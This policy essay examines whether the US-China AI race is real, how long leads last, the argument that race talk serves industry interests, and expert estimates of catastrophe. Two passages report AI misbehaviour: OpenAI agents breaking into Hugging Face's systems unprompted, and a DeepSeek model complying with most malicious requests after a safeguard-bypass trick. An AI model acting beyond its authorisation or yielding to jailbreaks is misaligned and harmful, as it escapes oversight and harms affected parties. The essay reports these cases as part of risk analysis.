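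In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. Anthropic's model had come out only a month earlier. But British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), and hacking matters more than web design to anyone worried about military power. Bauschard asks what it means to "lead in AI", since one country can have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories.

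The gap may now be widening. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

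Even a nine-month lead is shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes the United States can secure by 2028. It is also far smaller than the lead Anthropic once described in a pitch deck for investors, where it predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That could still happen with later models, but so far the leaders have not pulled away from everyone else.

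### How long a lead lasts

Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying, using a technique called distillation, in which developers train a new model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic competes with these companies, but Chinese documents also provide evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports.

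China also gets access to advanced chips despite the export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Some Chinese companies use advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. As of May 2026, the law did not prevent this because it covered sales but not remote use. The United States has at times loosened the controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, which suggests that it does not put winning above every other goal.

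Theft would be worse than distillation. A distilled model usually falls short of the original, but someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store everything it has learned, has the model itself. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while such theft remains possible, and says the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile government. A single theft would also capture more progress the faster AI improves itself. In the invented example, a spy who stole the American AI after five months would take more than four years' worth of progress.

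This weakens the third step of the argument for racing, since a country can't dominate a rival for long with a system the rival also has. It also weakens the case against slowing down. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capabilities into those it develops itself and those it derives from the United States. If a large share is derived, an American slowdown would slow China too, because China would have less to copy and would need to do its own research to get ahead.

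Computing power is harder to copy than a model. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The United States therefore has a fragile lead of several months in models and a much sturdier one in chips, provided the export controls hold.

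### From better models to military power

Anthropic expects that a government could put a new model's abilities to military use within weeks. That is plausible for hacking, which needs only software. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained crews, and Bauschard objects that Amodei's argument treats these as if they hardly mattered. Amodei's own argument from 2025 suggests that they matter a good deal. If industry could give China a commanding lead when both countries had equally good AI, industry could also compensate for China's AI being a few months behind.

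China's nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would be decisive even against them, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon doubts this because a threatened country could take countermeasures.

Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. If missile defences have a 90% chance of stopping each of the remaining 15, there is still a 79% chance that at least one gets through. Defences that stop 99% reduce that chance to 14%. But if the country had foreseen the danger and built 1,500 warheads, 75 would survive the attack, and the chance of at least one getting through the better defences would be 53%. Few presidents would accept those odds of losing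 a city, especially with a system that nobody had used in a war.

A superintelligence might find some way around this that no one has thought of, or it might not need to. A country whose economy grew many times faster than its rivals' could dominate them without firing a missile, and one that could break into any computer might block its enemy's launch orders. Fearon's argument gives reason to think a quick military victory is unlikely, but it is weaker against a slower kind of dominance.

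The same reasoning should reassure Americans who fear falling behind. The United States has thousands of nuclear weapons too, so a Chinese lead of a few months would not let China disarm it. American computing power would also help. If the United States started with nine units of computing power and China with one, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5.

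### An authoritarian winner

Anthropic gives the clearest defence of the fourth step. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited how much they could repress. AI could do that work, and an AI police force would not refuse orders. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities already use facial recognition and other surveillance on a large scale. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, agree that it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent.

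They also point out that if the United States alone had superintelligence, whoever controlled it might become a dictator at home. The fourth step is therefore an argument against anyone having a decisive advantage. It supports an American advantage only if Congress, the courts and the voters could still restrain a president who commanded a superintelligence.

Supporters of the race also have to decide how a permanent dictatorship compares with losing control of AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Someone who thinks dictatorship is worse than extinction can make that choice without bias. But most people under dictatorships seem to prefer being alive, and even a dictatorship with AI police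 might end some day.

Since all the steps have to hold, the conclusion is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each of the first four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a chance of about 24%. That is still too high to ignore, and worrying about it isn't fixation. But anyone who thinks a 24% chance of disaster justifies enormous effort can't consistently dismiss a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe as speculation.

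### Spending the lead on safety

The two arguments for racing are in tension. The first is that a few months could decide who dominates the world. If so, a government will be very reluctant to give up any of those months for safety work, but the second argument depends on its doing so.

The US lead may also be too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he would slow down only by the length of the US lead over China, which Epoch AI estimates at seven months on average. The remaining 5 to 17 months would have to come from a wider lead or an agreement with China. Amodei wants to pursue both by keeping the export controls and seeking cooperation on safety.

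The lead over China belongs to the American industry as a whole, and a company that stopped for seven months would fall behind its American competitors long before a Chinese company caught up. American companies can therefore use the lead to take more time for safety only if they slow down together, which may require help from the government.

Parrack is more optimistic, because the United States can rebuild its lead. If an American company uses a six-month lead to work on safety, a Chinese company might catch up. But if the American company then does research 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one, it will be six months ahead again in a little under seven months. Slowing down might also lose less time than it seems to. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a release it cancelled over safety concerns, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these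 delays.

Amodei's view shows that someone can want a lead without ignoring danger. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He also said that both countries would keep pushing forward "absent very strong evidence of danger". By September 2026 he thought there was such evidence, and he was willing to accept a shorter lead, but not to lose it.

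### Which stakes are zero-sum

Supporters and critics of the race often talk past each other because AI involves several stakes at once.

| Stake | What happens to one country when the other gains |
|---|---|
| Being first | It loses its chance to be first |
| Military standing | It loses about as much |
| Share of the world market for AI | It loses some share, but the market can grow |
| AI in each country's own economy | It loses little, and may gain through trade |
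| New medicines and scientific discoveries | It usually gains too |
| Keeping AI under control | It gains too |

Anthropic's policy paper divides the competition between the United States and China into four fronts, not all of them zero-sum. The two countries compete directly to have the most capable models, which only one can have at a time, and to sell AI to the rest of the world. The other two fronts are how well each country uses AI at home and how stable it stays while its economy changes. An American hospital that uses AI well takes nothing from a Chinese one, and an economic crisis in either country would hurt the other.

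Even military rivals share an interest in safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The two governments competed for power almost everywhere, but neither wanted the other's weapons to go off by mistake. Rendall and colleagues think countries should share methods of controlling AI for the same reason.

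Supporters of the race are therefore partly right. An American general who thinks a gain in China's military power is a loss for the United States is mostly correct. A president who thinks the same way about medicine, trade or the control of AI is making the zero-sum mistake that psychologists describe. The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" lumps these cases together. Anthropic does better in a paper warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, although it ends the paper by hoping that democracies will be "winning in 2028".

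A decisive advantage would make nearly every row of the table except the last zero-sum, because the winner could also take the markets and decide who got the medicines. Whether leaders are biased therefore depends more on the third step than on the others.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Some critics accept that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage and think this makes racing a worse idea. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If the United States races because superintelligence would let it dominate China, China has an equally good reason to stop it, by force if necessary. Haste would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. And if the United States won and kept control, so much power in a few hands could destroy the democracy it had raced to protect.

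Rendall and colleagues name three risks of racing. The United States could lose the race, since at most one side can win. It could provoke a war, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Or humans could lose control of AI, because racing leaves less time for safety research and makes cooperation on it harder. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain and underestimate the risks. Bauschard notices a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that AI will do whatever the Chinese government wants.

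That contradiction is smaller than it looks. Amodei does not know which outcome would happen, so he can reasonably fear both, and his argument allows for either. But the objection counts against people who talk only about beating China. To win anything, the United States would have to build a superintelligence that obeys it, and racing makes that harder.

The danger of war is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless, and they are not sure an attack would work. Governments may also not believe in superintelligence until it exists. But this is an uncomfortable defence for supporters of the race, because it relies on China's leaders rejecting the argument that convinced the Americans. They might quickly change their minds if AI visibly began to improve itself at great speed.

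The best reply is that if only the careful companies slow down, a less careful one may take the lead and build the first superintelligence. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of last year. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

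These figures show that Chinese models are easier to misuse, not that they are harder to control. The most alarming loss of control so far happened at an American company in the summer of 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. A Chinese lead might still be more dangerous, but it's hard to be sure when American companies have such accidents too. Rendall and colleagues also think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. That judgment now looks a little harsh, since the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has backed the idea of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

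In any case, the reply is an argument only against a slowdown longer than the lead. If the United States is seven months ahead, it can spend several more months on safety and still be first. Amodei and Parrack want roughly this, and most objections to racing don't apply to it, because those objections are about countries that build AI as fast as they can.

The risk of provoking China still applies. American officials may see a lead of 12 to 24 months as room for safety work, but Chinese officials could see it as preparation for domination, as in any security dilemma. Aschenbrenner expected China to accept a deal once it knew it could not win, and Anthropic also thinks talks are most promising when the United States is far ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. If Salib is right,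 insisting on keeping a larger lead will make it harder for the United States to get an agreement that would let both countries slow down.

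## The case that the race is a story promoted by those who gain from it

Salib's warning that China will not accept permanent second place assumes that China is trying to come first. Some researchers doubt that it is, at least in superintelligence. They think American companies and officials talk about a race with China because doing so brings them money, contracts and lighter regulation. If these researchers are right, the zero-sum framing is more a way to get those benefits than an error, and explaining zero-sum bias to the companies and officials would change little, because they may not believe what they say.

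This view concerns only the race between countries, not the one between companies.

### From a warning about rhetoric to a charge against companies

Talk of an AI race increased sharply in 2017. That year China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019).

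Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), two Cambridge researchers, gave an early warning about this language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They considered the dangers of race talk as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They did not call the race imaginary. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced its ambitions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) went further and held that a race had in practice long since begun.

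In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found only one competitor trying to win, and a race needs at least two. He concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

He accepts part of the argument for racing. Passages in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* show that he thinks AI might one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He disagrees with people like Aschenbrenner mainly about whether China is pursuing that advantage now. He also explains how the idea of a race can unite people who want superintelligence with people who consider it a fantasy but want their country to lead in an important ordinary technology. Both groups end up supporting many of the same policies.

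### Who talks about the race, and what they ask for

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how the technology industry has used the race with China to influence policy. A companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, gives examples from nearly a decade.

| Year | Who | Claim about China | Request or aim |
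|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Its companies would pull ahead if the US restricted innovations such as facial recognition | Lighter regulation |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt | Its progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
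| 2024 | A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | It would take the lead if California required safety tests | Defeat of the California bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI, on the AI Action Plan | Its "autocratic, authoritarian AI" might prevail | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

One American official later concluded that Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

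The strongest evidence is that companies use the threat of losing to China to argue for opposite policies, each of which suits the business of the company proposing it. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

However, lobbyists put every request in terms that officials like. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. How often a company mentions China may therefore reflect its audience more than its beliefs. A collection of examples also can't show how often companies used other arguments, or whether the policies would have been different without the talk of a race. California's governor, for example, said he vetoed the safety bill because it singled out the most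 expensive models instead of the riskiest uses.

Making money from a claim doesn't prove that someone doubts it. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He has gained from the story, but someone who bets on their own forecast probably believes it. Transformer accepts that some promoters of the race are sincere.

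### The race as an argument against rules

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines one use of the framing in detail. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that the belief depends on three assumptions, all of them false:

- a country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead
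- rules slow innovation down a great deal
- getting ahead without rules makes a country safer

Abiri challenges the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The 2% gap probably understates how far behind China was, as other small gaps in test scores do, but even a seven-month lead would hardly count as lasting.

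His case against the second assumption is weaker, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Even if pollution limits led car makers to invent better cars, mandatory safety tests might not lead AI companies to invent better AI. On the third assumption, he argues that a country without rules makes it easier for its enemies to obtain dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. If its rivals drop their rules too, everyone becomes less safe.

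Abiri thinks belief in the race survives because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want a simple story, and the public is ready to see competition everywhere. For the last point he cites Kahneman and Renshon's work on biases that favour hawks. The story's zero-sum framing may therefore persuade people more easily if they already tend to think in zero-sum terms.

He also finds people in China making the argument against rules, which weakens the claim that Americans invented the race almost alone. The argument does not always succeed in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

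### Snyder's theory and the missile gap

The political scientist Jack Snyder offered a general explanation for exaggerated threats in *Myths of Empire* (1991). Some groups, such as arms makers or a branch of the armed forces, gain a great deal from rivalry with another country, while everyone else bears a small share of the burden. These groups often know more about the foreign threat than the public does, so few people can contradict them when they exaggerate it. Groups with different aims may support each other's exaggerations, and some people come to believe their own propaganda.

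*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the AI industry's lobbying with such cases. The comparison is only partly right, because AI companies know better than anyone what their next models can do but have no special knowledge of what China's leaders want. An air force with secret photographs of enemy bases has a much better chance of misleading the public about the enemy.

The missile gap of the late 1950s is an example of an exaggerated threat. After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The table compares estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in 1961 with the number it had.

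| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist, 1958 | 1,000 |
| US Air Force intelligence, August 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 |
| US Army and Navy intelligence, August 1960 | 50 |
| US intelligence agencies together, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Number established later | about 4 |

The estimates from August 1960 matched the interests of those who made them. The Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and missiles, gave the highest figure, while the Army and the Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest.

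But even the Army and Navy's estimate of 50 missiles was about 12 times the actual number, 4, though they had little reason to exaggerate. Self-interest can explain why another service estimated 200, but not why all the estimates were far too high. Until American satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, the agencies were largely guessing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also misled them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

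John F. Kennedy used a supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Within a year his administration knew that the gap did not exist, but it continued to expand the American missile force. So belief in the gap can't have been the only reason for the build-up.

An AI gap is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and the supporters of racing disagree about China's intentions, which are harder to check.

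### Whether China is racing for the same prize

China's published plans contain little about superintelligence. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It is mainly about using AI throughout an economy that has to cope with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those inventions changed the world, but no country gained permanent control of it by having them first.

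China's government has instead set targets for adoption, aiming for use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition*. It also wants other countries to use Chinese AI. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a strategy of making models cheap, free to download and easy to export, so that China could dominate AI without having the most powerful model.

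In *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, divides China's AI effort into several races. Chinese companies compete to get more out of limited computing power, to spread AI through the economy, and to put it into physical machines such as robots. China is strong in the last of these, with 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. It is less clear whether China leads the United States in adoption, since CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing the two countries contradict each other.

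Spending also suggests different priorities. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The Chinese government has announced that it will invest 1 trillion yuan (around $140 billion) in AI and robotics, just over a fifth of what those companies planned to spend in a single year. But Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant government spending, but a listener could easily have got the wrong idea of who was ahead.

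Low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition, though. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips, and they have less capital than their American rivals. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would therefore make little sense for them to bet everything on AGI. If so, China may be pursuing other goals in AI partly because the United States has restricted its access to chips, and it might change its plans if it had more of them.

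Chinese ambitions also appear to be growing. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said they want to build it too. In its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese AI leaders have reportedly been warned not to travel to the United States, in case the Americans detain them or press them for secrets. These warnings suggest that the government sees AI as more than just another useful technology.

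The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may not have superhuman machines in mind. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. They may want AGI as much as Altman does but see no point in building the same enormous data centres.

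A secret project is possible, since governments don't always publish their most important plans. But a state project to build AGI with today's methods would need a huge number of chips in one programme, and Transformer reports no concerted government effort to centralise computing power. Osaji does say that Beijing is taking control of where companies build data centres. That could make it easier to gather the chips later, but it is also an ordinary way to save electricity and money.

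Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, so the race is not entirely fiction, although China's government does not appear to be racing to superintelligence. The United States looks similar. Its companies are doing most of the racing, and Sriram Krishnan, while advising the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If we judged the US government by what its officials say about AGI, we might conclude that it isn't racing either. *China is betting on spreading AI* (Choyleva, 2026) argues that China can pursue the most advanced AI and widespread use at the same time, so China's interest in factories and exports doesn't rule out an interest in AGI.

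### Selling chips to a rival

The United States has not acted like a country in a race for survival either. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Trump administration still described AI as a race but loosened the controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200.

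David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said winning the AI race meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he preferred that China run its AI on American chips rather than learn to make its own. This strategy is coherent if the goal is market share, but if the goal is a decisive advantage from superintelligence, it means selling a rival what it most needs to win.

The change also suited Nvidia. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes it partly to American technology companies that had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for markets abroad. The two administrations used the same slogan to justify both withholding chips from China and selling them to it, which is what we would expect if the race were mainly a way to win support for policies that people wanted for other reasons. But the administrations may have sincerely disagreed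 about what there was to win.

### When an interested party is right

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A roofer who says your roof leaks wants your money, but the roof may still leak. The profit motive is a reason to give the claim less weight as evidence.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing to superintelligence. An independent expert would warn of such a race 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The expert's warning should raise the person's estimate to 63%, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. A company that wants a government contract might issue the warning 95% of the time if the race were real and 90% of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise the estimate only from 30% to 31%.

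The company's warning is almost no evidence either way, so someone who lowered their estimate from 30% to 5% on learning that OpenAI had asked for subsidies would also be making a mistake. We need evidence that doesn't depend on the companies, such as Chinese budgets, plans and chip purchases.

Chinese officials who deny that there is a race deserve the same caution, since they would probably say so even if China were racing.

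### How the story can come true

Even if American companies largely invented the race, China's government can't be sure they don't mean what they say. American officials have promised to dominate AI and have restricted its access to chips, so it might reasonably prepare for the worst. This can start a security dilemma even if neither side wants a race.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" already under way, in which the United States takes more aggressive measures to hold back Chinese AI and China looks for ways to put pressure on the United States in return, possibly around Taiwan. According to Phenomenal World, the Biden administration's chip restrictions were at least as likely to stimulate Chinese innovation as to contain it.

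Race talk can also weaken people in the rival country who favor caution. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. An American official who wants China to take safety seriously therefore has a reason to avoid such language, even if it is accurate.

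Similarly, the missile gap that Kennedy had warned about did eventually appear. In 1961 the United States was well ahead in ICBMs, and it went on to build about a thousand. The Soviet Union responded with a large build-up of its own, and by 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. American exaggeration was only one cause. The Soviet Union would probably have wanted more than four missiles anyway, and its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave it another reason to build them.

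*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what they would do after winning. It grants that a country can easily win if nobody else is racing. But if its rival then starts racing and builds AGI a year or two later, the winner has gained a short lead and a determined competitor. Supporters can say this would be enough only if they expect the lead to bring a decisive advantage.

It is too early to say whether American talk has drawn China into a race to superintelligence. There is still little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. China's growing interest in AGI followed years of American warnings and chip controls, but it also followed rapid progress in AI, which might have caught Beijing's attention anyway. In autumn 2026 the two governments were holding talks on AI, which the White House calls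 talks on "superintelligence", according to Liu and Widder. Chinese officials may therefore have to form a view on superintelligence even if their own plans hardly mention it.

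## Whether leaders overlook the danger or accept it

A leader who builds AI as fast as possible may never have thought about a catastrophe, or may have worried about one for years and gone ahead anyway. The two look the same from outside, since both spend the same money and release the same models, but only the first is neglecting a probability. To judge how much of the race is due to probability neglect, we need to know how much danger leaders see and why it doesn't stop them.

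### Four states of mind

At least four states of mind could lead someone to race despite the danger.

| State of mind | Is it probability neglect? | What might change the leader's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Never considering the risk | Yes | Hearing about it |
| Considering it and judging it negligible | Only if the judgment is careless | Better evidence |
| Discounting it because it is shared or distant | No | Legal liability, or rivals who would also stop |
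| Knowingly accepting it | No | A higher estimate of the risk, or a lower one of the benefits |

Leaders neglect the risk if they have assumed AI is safe and stopped thinking about it, but not if they have studied the evidence and think the risk is tiny.

Leaders who believe a risk is large but give it little weight in their decisions can easily be mistaken for leaders who don't believe in it. Suppose five companies are almost level, and the head of one thinks that together they create a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that company withdrew, the other four would carry on, and the chance would fall only to 19%. The head believes the danger is 20% but bases the decision on the 1-point difference, and so behaves like someone who thinks AI is nearly safe. Likewise, a politician who cares only about the next four years will ignore most of a risk that builds up over a century, however accurately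 they estimate it.

A leader who knowingly accepts the risk counts all the harm, including harm to other people, and still prefers racing to the alternatives.

### The atmosphere and the Trinity test

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb took a remote risk of catastrophe seriously and then tested the bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and make it fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. This could happen only if the reaction released energy faster than the hot air lost it, so the physicists compared the two rates. Hans Bethe soon concluded that the air would lose energy too quickly. The Americans set off the bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, in the Trinity test.

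Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which they finished in 1946, a year after the test. They found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, even on assumptions that favoured ignition, but they still recommended more work on the question.

The participants later disagreed about what they had decided. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe said there had never been any such chance. Neither account describes probability neglect, since the physicists judged the risk negligible in Bethe's and were willing to accept a tiny one in Compton's.

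A careful calculation can still be wrong. In 1954 American designers assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would hardly react, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. If there was one chance in 1,000 that the Trinity calculation contained a mistake that serious, and a 1% chance that the air would ignite if it did, the total risk was ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit.

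Nobody can do a similar calculation for losing control of AI because no theory gives the rates to compare, so the only available figures are people's opinions.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The best-known opinions date from October 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,321 of these researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

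The answers depended on the wording. A different group considered only the possibility that humans would be unable to control advanced AI, and their median estimate was 10%. That is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them combined. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

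Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions in Grace and colleagues' survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in the danger. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited answered the survey.

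Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered almost the same question, and their mean answer was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. People who come to such events are probably more worried than most. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and some may never have considered the risk before being surveyed about it.

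The newest forecasts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The report defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate estimates of the risk if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and if it can match or surpass the best humans by then. The table gives their median answers.

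| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If Amodei is right that progress has been much faster since the summer, the bottom row matters more. A 10% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity means an expected loss of at least 80 million lives. But a president who looked no further than 2030 would see only a tenth of that risk.

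The panel's definition includes people using AI to kill on that scale, as well as loss of control. It leaves out smaller disasters, which the panel considers much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the public gave 35%.

Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, have tended to consider extinction from AI less likely than AI experts do. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. Individual researchers differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy).

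Many of these estimates are too high to call the catastrophe a low-probability event. A 5% risk is 500 times Buffon's threshold for ignoring a danger and about 17,000 times the limit Compton remembered. A leader who agrees with LeCun and never thinks about the matter again can fairly be said to neglect an unlikely catastrophe. But one who agrees with the median researcher and races anyway is either knowingly taking a large risk or failing to act on their own estimate.

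Researchers may do the same. In another survey of AI researchers, only 3% named existential risks as their biggest worry about AI. These were not the same people who gave the 5% median, but the contrast suggests that someone can think extinction fairly likely and still worry mostly about something else.

### What the heads of AI companies say

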